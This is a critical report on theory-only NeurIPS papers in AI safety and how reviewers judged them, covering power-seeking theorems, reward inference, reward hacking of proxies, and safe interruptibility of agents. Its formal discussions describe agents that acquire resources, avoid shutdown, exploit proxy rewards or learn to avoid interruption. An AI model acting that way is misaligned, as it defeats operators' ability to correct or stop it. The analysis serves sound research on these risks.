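The 2019 preprint made much stronger claims than the accepted paper. Turner wrote that optimal farsighted agents "will usually acquire resources" and will generally act to avoid deactivation. He concluded from his main theorem that most real-world reinforcement learning agents would be "malign" if they behaved optimally and gave enough weight to the future. He also said that reasonable interpretations of the theorems contradicted well-known sceptics, including Steven Pinker.

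The theorem behind these statements was about how much each possible future contributes to a state's POWER. With uniformly random rewards, if going one way contributes 100 times as much as going another, it is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal. This is correct but weaker than it seems, because a future contributes to POWER, by definition, only through the goals for which it is optimal. A large contribution therefore already implies that the future is optimal for many goals. The preprint warns that a future's contribution is different from the POWER of the state it leads to.

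The preprint also assumed that the environment was deterministic and that every state's reward came independently from the same distribution. Turner said that without the second assumption he could not prove much of interest, because a tailored distribution could make any part of the environment attractive. That assumption is strong, since designers do tailor rewards.

Four co-authors later joined the project, and the claims became more conditional. The podcast announcement *TASP Ep 3 Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* reproduces an intermediate abstract that gives only "sufficient conditions" for optimal policies to seek power. By June 2021, the statement about acquiring resources had become a conjecture. In July, Turner added a note to his forum post saying that the theorems no longer required identically distributed rewards.

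Orbits made this possible. If a reward function is tailored so that only shutdown has value, its orbit also includes the versions in which only room A, B or C has value, so shutdown is not optimal in three of the four versions. The older results follow as a special case, because rearranging identically distributed rewards leaves their distribution unchanged, and the orbit has only one member. The newer results need a weaker assumption about rewards, but their conclusion is also weaker. The older results gave the probability that an action is optimal under a stated distribution, while the newer ones count rearrangements and leave open which of them a designer would choose.

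The abstract of the accepted paper says that "certain environmental symmetries are sufficient" for optimal policies to tend to seek power, and names two ways of doing so: keeping options available and heading for larger sets of end states. The conclusion cautions that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. This caution was already in the June 2021 preprint, so the reviewers didn't necessarily ask for it. According to a library's record, Turner and colleagues updated the preprint again after the paper was accepted.

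### Agents that don't behave optimally

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2022). An earlier abstract in Turner's thesis said only that agents won't be perfectly optimal. The published abstract says that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal".

The 2022 theorem applies to any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the choice falls in a set of outcomes A, and p(B | θ) the probability that it falls in B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement that turns every setting favouring A into one favouring B. If n different rearrangements do this, always produce permitted settings and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit

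number of settings favouring B ≥ n × number of settings favouring A

The proof is the swapping argument again. Each setting that favours A produces n settings that favour B, and no two of these coincide.

For the robot with one shutdown state and three rooms, n is 3, which gives the exact ratio of 18 to 6. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that the rooms would do at least as well as shutdown. Retargetability also applies to procedures that don't involve rewards. A rule that picks A when θ is 1 and B when θ is anything from 2 to 6 is retargetable, because swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice. A rule that always picks A isn't retargetable, because its choice doesn't depend on θ.

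By this standard, a procedure that picks an end state at random also tends to seek power. Whatever θ is, it is more likely to pick one of the two pieces of fruit than the one ghost. The word "seek" is misleading because the procedure isn't pursuing anything. The theorem shows that choices tend to fall in the larger set. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the larger set contains and how competently the system can reach it.

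### The argument about Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's longest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. Rewards are rare, so many learning algorithms do badly at it. Turner and Tadepalli discuss how often different procedures would leave the first room.

They start with the player's first move, a choice among five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A procedure that picks the action with the highest reward is retargetable from "down" to the other four with n = 4. They prove the same for a simple learning algorithm that tries the actions, estimates their rewards and picks the best.

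Next, they consider an agent that maximises a reward that depends only on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because the score, the items and the room can all be different. If there are n times as many such screens, then at least n times as many rearrangements of any reward function favour leaving as favour staying. This is a huge majority, but it is counted over reward functions that can assign unrelated values to screens that differ by one point in the score, and hardly anyone would train an agent on such a reward.

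In the final, more realistic version, the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, with a separate weight for each kind of item. Suppose an algorithm can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms to the right, where there is a sword. If the weights are positive and all different, and the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two weights makes the agent leave for the sword. The algorithm is therefore retargetable, but only with n = 1, so the guarantee falls to at least half of the rearrangements.

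This part of the argument is oddly cautious. Turner and Tadepalli say that the agent can also finish with both items, which is worth more than the key alone whenever the sword has a positive weight. An agent that reliably found the best outcome would therefore leave regardless of the order of the weights, and no exchange would be needed.

Turner and Tadepalli give DQN, a well-known deep learning method from 2015, as an example of an algorithm that can't be retargeted by changing the weights. It explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of these reward functions. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 method that explores much better, to be highly retargetable. They infer that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people value a method that can train an agent for many different tasks. From this they infer that advanced agents will tend to seek power.

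The inference is plausible, but two steps need evidence. First, being able to train an agent for many tasks doesn't imply that exchanging rewards turns every setting that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Second, the claim about Go-Explore is a testable prediction about the result of training the algorithm with different weights, but Turner and Tadepalli report no training runs and describe their analysis of the game as semi-formal.

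Another question is what θ belongs to. In a forum exchange involving Elstner, one participant pointed out that changing the reward function of a modern system usually means training a new agent. The theorem then compares the results of many possible training runs and doesn't show what one existing agent would do if its goals changed. The participants disagreed about whether this was a misreading of the paper or a weakness in it, and one of them thought it weakened the theorems "a fair bit".

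### Turner's reassessment and the question of relevance

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his forum post, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions. The note is about the post, but the 2021 paper depends on the same picture. Turner thought the 2022 paper treated reward functions more realistically.

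His objection concerns the difference between an optimal policy and a trained one. An optimal policy takes account of the reward of every state. In training, only the rewards an agent receives affect it, by changing its network so that some behaviour becomes more or less likely. Turner and Tadepalli note that these changes don't ensure that the agent will try to maximise reward in new situations.

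Suppose the robot visits only rooms A and B during training and is never shut down. Swapping the rewards for room C and shutdown may change the optimal policy, but it can't change the trained robot, which never received either reward. The 24 assignments therefore give only 12 different training signals. What the robot does when it first has a chance to avoid shutdown depends on how its training generalises, and one can't determine that by counting reward functions.

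Turner had answered another objection in 2019, that nobody would give a powerful agent a random goal. He said that the theorem put the burden of proof on designers, who should have a specific reason to believe that their reward function won't lead to power-seeking if most do. This is a fair demand, but it may often be easy to meet. A designer who rewards a robot for switching off when asked has deliberately chosen an unusual member of the orbit, and its rarity is no evidence that the choice will fail. The demand is harder to meet when designers can't tell what goal their training has produced, which is the situation that worries many safety researchers. The theorems are suggestive in that situation only if the possible goals are spread over outcomes roughly as the counting assumes.

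Philosophers have reached similarly mixed conclusions. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) finds that random desires favour choices that leave more choices for later, but that this at best weakly supports predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems don't establish the danger. Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea but argues that it may predict little, since it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

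### What the reviewers could judge

The reviews of both power-seeking papers should be on OpenReview, but we could not consult them, so we can only infer the reviewers' reasons. The acknowledgements in both papers thank the anonymous reviewers for feedback but don't describe it.

Reviewers were in a good position to judge correctness. The swapping argument takes a few lines, and anyone can test it on four states. The general theorems are harder to check because they rely on a long series of definitions and their full proofs are in the appendices. Relevance was harder still to judge, because a reviewer would have had to decide whether trained agents resemble optimal ones, whether shutdown is one state or many, and whether rearranged rewards represent the goals that training might produce. The proofs don't answer these questions, and Turner changed his mind about relevance without withdrawing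 a theorem.

The 2021 paper fits the familiar-formalism explanation well. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely use MDPs, and Turner and colleagues needed only a new definition of power and some elementary facts about permutations. The tractable-setting explanation fits less well, because the examples are tiny but the theorems cover every finite MDP with the right symmetry. The symmetry condition is decidable in principle for a small deterministic environment, since a program could test it by trying every relabelling of the states. But 20 states have more than 10¹⁸ relabellings, and Turner and colleagues don't propose such a test. The condition is also only sufficient, so an environment that fails it may still favour power-seeking.

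The subject may also have helped the paper get accepted. In 2019 several prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, argued publicly about whether AI systems would seek power, and the accepted abstract presents the theory as a way to clarify that discussion. Reviewers who knew about the debate would have been easy to persuade that a precise definition of power was useful.

The 2022 paper's acceptance is more surprising. Its abstract and discussion include claims about learned policies, and its main example is a game that researchers routinely use to test algorithms, so a reviewer could easily have asked for an experiment with Go-Explore. NeurIPS accepted it without one, four years before telling reviewers in its guidance not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments.

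## Proofs about inferring and specifying human preferences, and their reviews

The power-seeking theorems take the reward function as given. Three other theory-only NeurIPS papers are about whether anyone could get the right one. In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), accepted in 2020, proves that optimising an incomplete list of what people value can leave them worse off than before. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that two reward functions hardly ever agree well enough for one to be a completely safe substitute for the other. NeurIPS has published the reviews of the first two papers.

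### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour with a reward and a planner. The reward gives the value of each action in each state. The planner, which contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases, turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. The paper assumes the observer already knows it perfectly, so watching for longer would reveal nothing new.

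For example, Ann eats fruit at work and cake at home. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for what Ann eats | Reward for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: fruit at work and cake at home, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations predict exactly what Ann does. But a robot stocking her kitchen would buy cake if it believed the first, fruit if it believed the second, and anything if it believed the third. Her friends might have a fourth explanation, that Ann would rather eat fruit everywhere but gives in to temptation at home. The general proof is also short. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy, so behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

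Choosing cautiously doesn't protect the robot either. Take any reward function R, and let a and b be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under it. A policy that earns v falls short of the best by a − v under R and by v − b under −R. These shortfalls add up to a − b, the largest possible shortfall under either function, so one of them is at least half of that. The human's behaviour is consistent with both R and −R, so whatever policy the robot follows, its shortfall may be at least half the largest possible. Everitt, Krakovna and others had proved this bound for robots whose reward signal is unreliable in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

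### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

Let K stand for this length, and let (p, R) be any planner and reward that fit the policy π. A program that outputs p and R needs only a short addition to output π, because it just has to apply p to R. So for some small constant c,

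K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Conversely, a program for π needs only a short addition to output any of the three pairs in the table. For the first pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. For each of these pairs,

K(pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

No explanation, including the true one, can therefore be much simpler than the three in the table. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits to an explanation, so even an observer who had narrowed the possibilities down to Ann's true reward and its exact opposite couldn't rely on simplicity to choose between them.

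The argument depends on c being small, which is true only in a "reasonable" programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation has a one-character name. Small differences in complexity also matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits makes one explanation 1,024 times as likely as another. The theorem allows differences of this size, but it gives no reason to expect the true explanation to be the simpler one.

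Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on evidence from psychology, that simplicity favours the wrong explanations. A true account of Ann's planner would have to describe her biases in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An accurate account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of this information isn't in the policy, because people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and even the same person's view can differ between occasions.

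### An uncomputable measure in an accepted paper

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If a program of 10,000 bits could do it, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. But that string would have a description only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

The paper's complexity measure is uncomputable, so nobody could use it to check which explanation of a real person's behaviour is simplest. The proof still works because it only compares complexities and never calculates one. None of the three reviewers objected that the measure is uncomputable, and the paper's acceptance is the strongest evidence so far that a safety paper doesn't need a decidable criterion to be accepted.

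An appendix considers alternatives that also count a program's running time, for example by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. These measures are computable for finite objects, since every program can be run up to a given length and time limit. The indifferent planner does just as well under them. The other two pairs do equally well only if the planner can read the reward function's source code and take a shortcut. Otherwise, the planner is slower because it has to work out what Ann would do once for every action it considers.

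The theorem covers inference from behaviour, so other evidence could still help. Another appendix gives the example of a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, or she may want her opponent to win and take his confident play as a sign that he will. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell which, if its variables mean what their names suggest. Otherwise the observer has to make assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as nearly rational, as people routinely do about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

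### What the reviewers of the 2018 paper wanted

In the first of the three reviews published with Armstrong and Mindermann, the reviewer who wanted experimental support also found the main claim unclear and doubted that the paper would have much impact, since it offered few solutions. The reviewer also made the good practical point that researchers already knew IRL can't identify a unique reward, and that existing methods still perform well enough at the tasks people use them for.

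No experiment could test whether the three explanations in the table predict the same behaviour. The request for evidence makes more sense for the conjecture, which depends on facts about human bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite other people's experiments for the conjecture instead of running their own. The complaint about solutions would matter less under the 2026 rules for Negative Results, which don't require a remedy.

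The second reviewer liked that the results apply to most existing approaches to IRL, and praised the intuitive explanations given with each theorem, including a comparison with Hume's argument that facts alone can't tell us what ought to be. The reviewer criticized only a confusing function and some typos.

The third reviewer objected that the bound on the robot's shortfall wasn't new, and also questioned a formal theorem in the submitted version about the complexity of the true explanation. The theorem assumed that a quantity calculated from the true planner and reward remained complex, by a margin of five times a constant C, even for someone who knew the policy. The reviewer thought that the authors had chosen the number five to make the proof work and that C might be very large, and asked for an upper limit on it. The rebuttal persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was reasonable,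 and the reviewer raised the score, but still thought the first result added little and advised the authors to emphasise simplicity instead.

A later version of the paper has no such theorem. It cites work submitted to ICLR 2019, so the authors must have revised it after the NeurIPS submission deadline. It presents its claim about the complexity of the true explanation only as a conjecture and credits Everitt and others with the bound. The authors apparently decided to claim less even though their defence had succeeded.

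### Optimising part of what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a world with several attributes that a person values. More of each is always better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. The person can include only some of these attributes in the robot's objective, called the proxy.

Let x₁ be a website's revenue and x₂ the well-being of its users, both measured relative to today. The owner's utility is x₁ + x₂, but the robot's proxy is x₁ alone. The constraints are

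x₁ + x₂/2 ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ −10

To raise revenue by 1, the robot has to lower well-being by 2. It keeps doing this until well-being reaches its minimum, at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −10. Utility is then −5, compared with 0 if the robot had done nothing.

The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could improve the proxy by lowering a missing attribute a little further.

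This need not make the person worse off. If the proxy were x₂ instead, and x₁ could fall no lower than −10, the robot would stop at x₁ = −10 and x₂ = 20, for a utility of 10. The second theorem identifies the worlds in which every incomplete proxy eventually does harm. In these worlds, for any level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Without a minimum for revenue, the website doesn't meet this condition, because the owner could keep exchanging 1 of revenue for 2 of well-being forever.

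When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves utility below any chosen level, however low, if the minimum of some missing attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, a robot could fully optimise some incomplete proxy without permanently pushing utility below a certain level. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the condition, as when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the one before.

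The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, utility starts at 16. A robot that raises revenue and engagement equally first brings all four attributes to 5 and utility to 20, the highest possible. It continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the others fall to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1.

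This example doesn't quite meet the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, although they say it does. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees up resources. In the example, lowering an attribute below 0 uses up resources, because its square grows. Utility therefore stops falling at 14.1, whereas under the theorem it could fall without limit.

They also prove that two remedies work within the model: making the robot keep every unmentioned attribute constant, and letting the person change the proxy regularly. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from an extra unit divided by the resources that unit uses. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive at the start because they are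 scarce. Once all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should switch the robot off. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

### The 2020 reviews and the request for more theory

NeurIPS published four reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). No reviewer asked for an experiment, though one noted in passing that the paper had no empirical results. The reviewers were more concerned about the paper's assumptions and its relevance to real systems.

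The first reviewer restated each theorem in a sentence of plain English to show how much it depended on its assumptions. The reviewer thought that the proofs were simple, that the model was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem, and that the authors had tried to make it seem more general than it was. But the reviewer wanted an even simpler model with linear utility, as well as more pictures and fewer proofs in the supplement. At first the reviewer placed the paper moderately below the acceptance threshold. When the authors promised to simplify the model, the reviewer raised the score to 7 and added that NeurIPS should publish long-term safety work too.

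This supports the tractable-setting explanation, since a simpler model was the reviewer's main reason for raising the score. It also shows that a small model can be a weakness if the authors seem to claim too much for it. The 2021 version only partly fulfills the promise, because the recommender example has linear utility but the theorems still cover utility functions in general. The reviewer had also complained that the proof of the first theorem was only in the supplement, and it is now in the main text.

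The second reviewer thought the problem was important but didn't recognise the model. The reviewer asked how the model's human related to standard economic models of choice, and how its robot related to reinforcement learning and bandit problems, and suggested basing the paper on existing models so that readers could see why the assumptions were justified. The familiar-formalism explanation predicts this kind of comment. The mathematics was ordinary constrained optimisation, which machine learning researchers know well, but the model built with it was new. The unfamiliar model counted against the paper, but the committee accepted it anyway.

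The third reviewer welcomed the formalisation of an idea that Stuart Russell and others had stated informally, that a system given an objective with some variables missing will often push those variables to extremes. However, the reviewer objected to the remedies. A robot that must keep unmentioned attributes constant would have to keep cutting back a growing tree in a garden. Choosing the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the person's true utility function, and anyone who knew that could give it to the robot instead. The reviewer said the rebuttal hadn't answered these points and left the evaluation unchanged.

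The fourth reviewer objected that the paper seemed to assume a general AI that could carry out any task, while existing systems had narrow purposes and engineers tested their objectives before using them. The reviewer also doubted that a single number could represent human preferences. The review praised the writing and called the result on constrained optimisation interesting, but concluded that the work had low significance. The authors then offered to relate the paper to a near-term problem, and the reviewer raised the score. The recommender example may have come from that offer, though the public record doesn't include the rebuttal.

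The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* lists three concerns: whether the results apply to current systems, whether the conditions are clear, and the dispute about the premise. The area chair thought the authors could clarify the conditions and that the technical contribution outweighed the other two concerns. The area chair also asked for more theory papers like this one, which raise interesting discussion "by formalizing accepted lore".

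The area chair valued the paper for making precise something researchers already believed, so its conclusion didn't have to be surprising. None of the three explanations at the beginning of this report includes that reason. Judging papers this way could work against those whose conclusions are new or disputed, including the surprising theorems sought under the later Negative Results rules.

### When one reward function can safely replace another

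Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem assumes something like diminishing returns. Skalse and colleagues dropped that assumption and considered every finite MDP, but they proved a weaker kind of failure. They call a proxy hackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy value can lower the true value, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as cleaning each room is all or nothing, because no single room can have a higher proxy value than two rooms.

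This guarantee fails when policies can choose actions at random. One policy cleans only the attic, which gives it a proxy value and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which gives it a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

The same thing happens in general because a policy's value is linear. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later visits discounted. A reward function therefore points in a direction in the space of these visit counts. Let u₁ and u₂ be arrows of length 1 in the directions of the two rewards, leaving out anything that no policy can affect. Now change the policy so that its visit counts move slightly in the direction u₁ − u₂. For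 each unit of movement along this vector, the two values, measured in each reward's own scale, change by

u₁ · (u₁ − u₂) = 1 − u₁ · u₂

u₂ · (u₁ − u₂) = u₁ · u₂ − 1

If the two rewards point in different directions, some change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. A pair is unhackable only if both rewards point the same way, and so rank all policies identically, or if one has no direction because it gives every policy the same value. The abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both cases. Neither case is much use for simplifying an objective.

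The argument requires that a policy can be changed slightly in any direction, which is possible whenever it gives every action some probability. The argument still applies if the robot is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also allow such changes. Restricting it to a finite list of policies can avoid this. Skalse and colleagues gradually rotate one reward until two policies that it ranked differently become tied. If they stop at the first tie, the new reward differs from the old one without reversing any of its rankings.

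They claimed that this works for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this isn't quite true. If the list has exactly two policies and the true reward ranks the first higher, any proxy that isn't constant must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable. The theorem is correct if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. The mistake is small and easy to fix, but it was in the statement of a numbered theorem, so acceptance at NeurIPS evidently doesn't guarantee that reviewers tested every theorem on its smallest case.

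The paper also gives a procedure for deciding whether a reward has a useful simplification, given a finite list of policies. A useful simplification creates ties between some policies without reversing any rankings or breaking existing ties. The procedure groups policies of equal value and compares the dimensions of certain sets of vectors, which a computer can do quickly if the list is short. Skalse and colleagues released software for exploring small cases. In one case with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. The paper is still theory-only because this is a calculation.

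Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts even a tiny disagreement about how to rank two policies, including policies that no training process would ever find. It also treats a bad policy that the proxy rewards in the same way as a good policy that the proxy fails to reward. The second is often harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy may not reward solving climate change, but the robot is unlikely to do that anyway. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice, so the theorem is weak evidence about any particular system, but it shows that designers can't expect to find a perfectly safe proxy just by leaving out details.

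NeurIPS lists the paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a poster with "Theory" among its keywords. The page has no reviews. The paper fits the 2020 area chair's request well. Researchers had collected many examples of reward hacking, such as a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting bonuses, but Skalse and colleagues gave what they call the first formal definition. They also used finite MDPs, so the second reviewer's complaint about an unfamiliar model would not have applied.

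### Newer theorems about learned rewards and models

Many developers now learn a reward function from people's choices between examples instead of writing it by hand. The impossibility theorem also applies to learned rewards, so later researchers have looked for weaker guarantees or reasons to expect worse failures.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under a repaired version of the reward. By definition, the reference policy can't score higher than the other under the repaired reward. An earlier theorem in the paper shows that it doesn't score higher under the true reward either, so the two rewards can't rank the pair in opposite orders, and the repaired reward is unhackable on it. This guarantee is much weaker than what Skalse and colleagues asked for, but it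 covers a choice that developers face, whether to replace a policy they trust with a new one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to an agent's model of its environment. If the model's errors change how it ranks policies, then any set of policies that leaves some room to vary the policy contains two that are ranked one way in the model and the opposite way in reality. The only exceptions are when all policies have the same value in the model or in reality. This requires a different proof because a policy's value isn't linear in the transition probabilities.

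The paper then asks how far ahead an agent can plan before the disagreements become large. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the most probability that the model puts in the wrong place for any action. No two policies can be ranked in opposite ways by more than ε on both sides as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With ε = 1 and a model error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends it to 101 steps, so making the model 100 times as accurate lets an agent plan only about nine times as far ahead. This kind of result is more useful than the impossibility theorem because an engineer who can estimate the model's error can calculate how far ahead the agent can safely plan.

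Other theorems give conditions under which a slightly wrong reward leads to very bad behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a reward that gives some credit to a useful intermediate state as well as to the final goal. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 100 but takes 1,000 time steps each time, while the intermediate state is worth nothing in itself. If the proxy gives a reward of 5 for each time step spent in the intermediate state, an agent earns more by staying there than by repeatedly pursuing the goal, which earns only about 0.1 per time step. The agent therefore never reaches the goal, although the proxy is correct everywhere else. People who rate an agent's progress could easily cause this error, because good progress looks valuable to them.

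In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a broader claim about very capable agents that optimise a fixed reward for outcomes. They compare two baselines. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over. The second is the best expected result when a capable agent optimises a reward chosen without any such information, which might lead it to rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume that the second is much worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between them.

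Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires a proxy that contains an impractically large amount of information about people's true preferences, measured as mutual information in bits. For example, a reward function trained only on 50,000 choices between two options can contain at most 50,000 bits about what people want. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

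The danger in this model depends heavily on the gap between the two baselines, and a proof cannot establish whether the real world has such a gap. The theorem also assumes a fixed objective, so it does not cover Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which a person keeps updating the proxy.

It is unclear whether a conference has accepted any of these four papers, so they are not yet evidence of how reviewers judge such work. Two related papers cited in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* did appear at main conferences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies*, at ICLR 2025, combines a new definition of reward hacking with a method for reducing it. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, in the AAAI 2026 proceedings, is a complexity analysis.

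## Proofs about interruption and correction, and their reviews

People may need to interrupt or correct a robot even if its designers have given it a sensible reward. In 2017, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) accepted two theory-only papers on this problem. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) works out when people can interrupt several learning agents without teaching them to avoid interruption. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) bounds the number of mistakes a person has to correct before an agent stops making them. A year earlier, the conference had accepted a related paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which combined proofs with a small simulated experiment. The reviews of all three papers are public,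 so we can see whether the experiment mattered to the reviewers.

### Learning nothing from an interruption

Orseau and Armstrong introduced the idea of safe interruptibility in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, its owner shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay inside, even though its owner only wanted to keep it dry.

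Whether the robot learns this depends on its algorithm. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each state. When one of these, Q-learning, updates its estimate for going outside, it adds the value of the best action available there, which is carrying a box. If we ignore discounting, the estimate approaches 1 and the robot keeps going out. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, adds the value of whatever the robot actually does next. Half the time that is the forced return, so the estimate approaches 0.5 and the robot stays in.

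Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment. Designers specify when an interruption can start, which policy the agent must then follow, and the probability θ that it complies. An agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 over time while the agent's own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't, but Sarsa gains it if its updates use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

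θ has to start below 1 because an agent that operators always interrupt in some state would never find out what its other actions do there. In one of the paper's schedules, the chance of trying a random action and the chance of ignoring an interruption both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. Their product shrinks like 1/n. Since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often. It also means that the agent sometimes disobeys. With the constant set to 1, it would still ignore one interruption in 100 after 10,000 visits.

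In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it can learn something from the human's decision. A safely interruptible agent has to learn nothing from interruptions, which can reduce its reward. The warehouse robot, for example, keeps making trips with a reward of 0.5 when it could get 0.6 inside. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers' reward function is correct, so an interruption contains no information about the reward the agent should have used.

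### When agents learn from each other's interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both cars are rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to drive too close, and Adam becomes too afraid to use his controls even on snow, although they still work.

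The 2016 definition compares the agent's policy with the best possible one. This doesn't work with several learners, because the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and their policies may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead define dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions on the learning process. Agents must be able to explore everything infinitely often while θ rises to 1, and the probability of each possible update, given the current Q-values, state and action, must not depend on θ.

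A simple game shows which learners can meet the second condition. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose B prefers 0 and picks it 90% of the time. An operator then starts forcing B to play 1 in nine rounds out of ten.

| How A learns | Average reward A records for playing 0, without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-action learner | 1 when B plays 0, and 0 when B plays 1 | the same |
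| Independent learner | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Independent learner that discards interrupted rounds | 0.9 | 0.9 |

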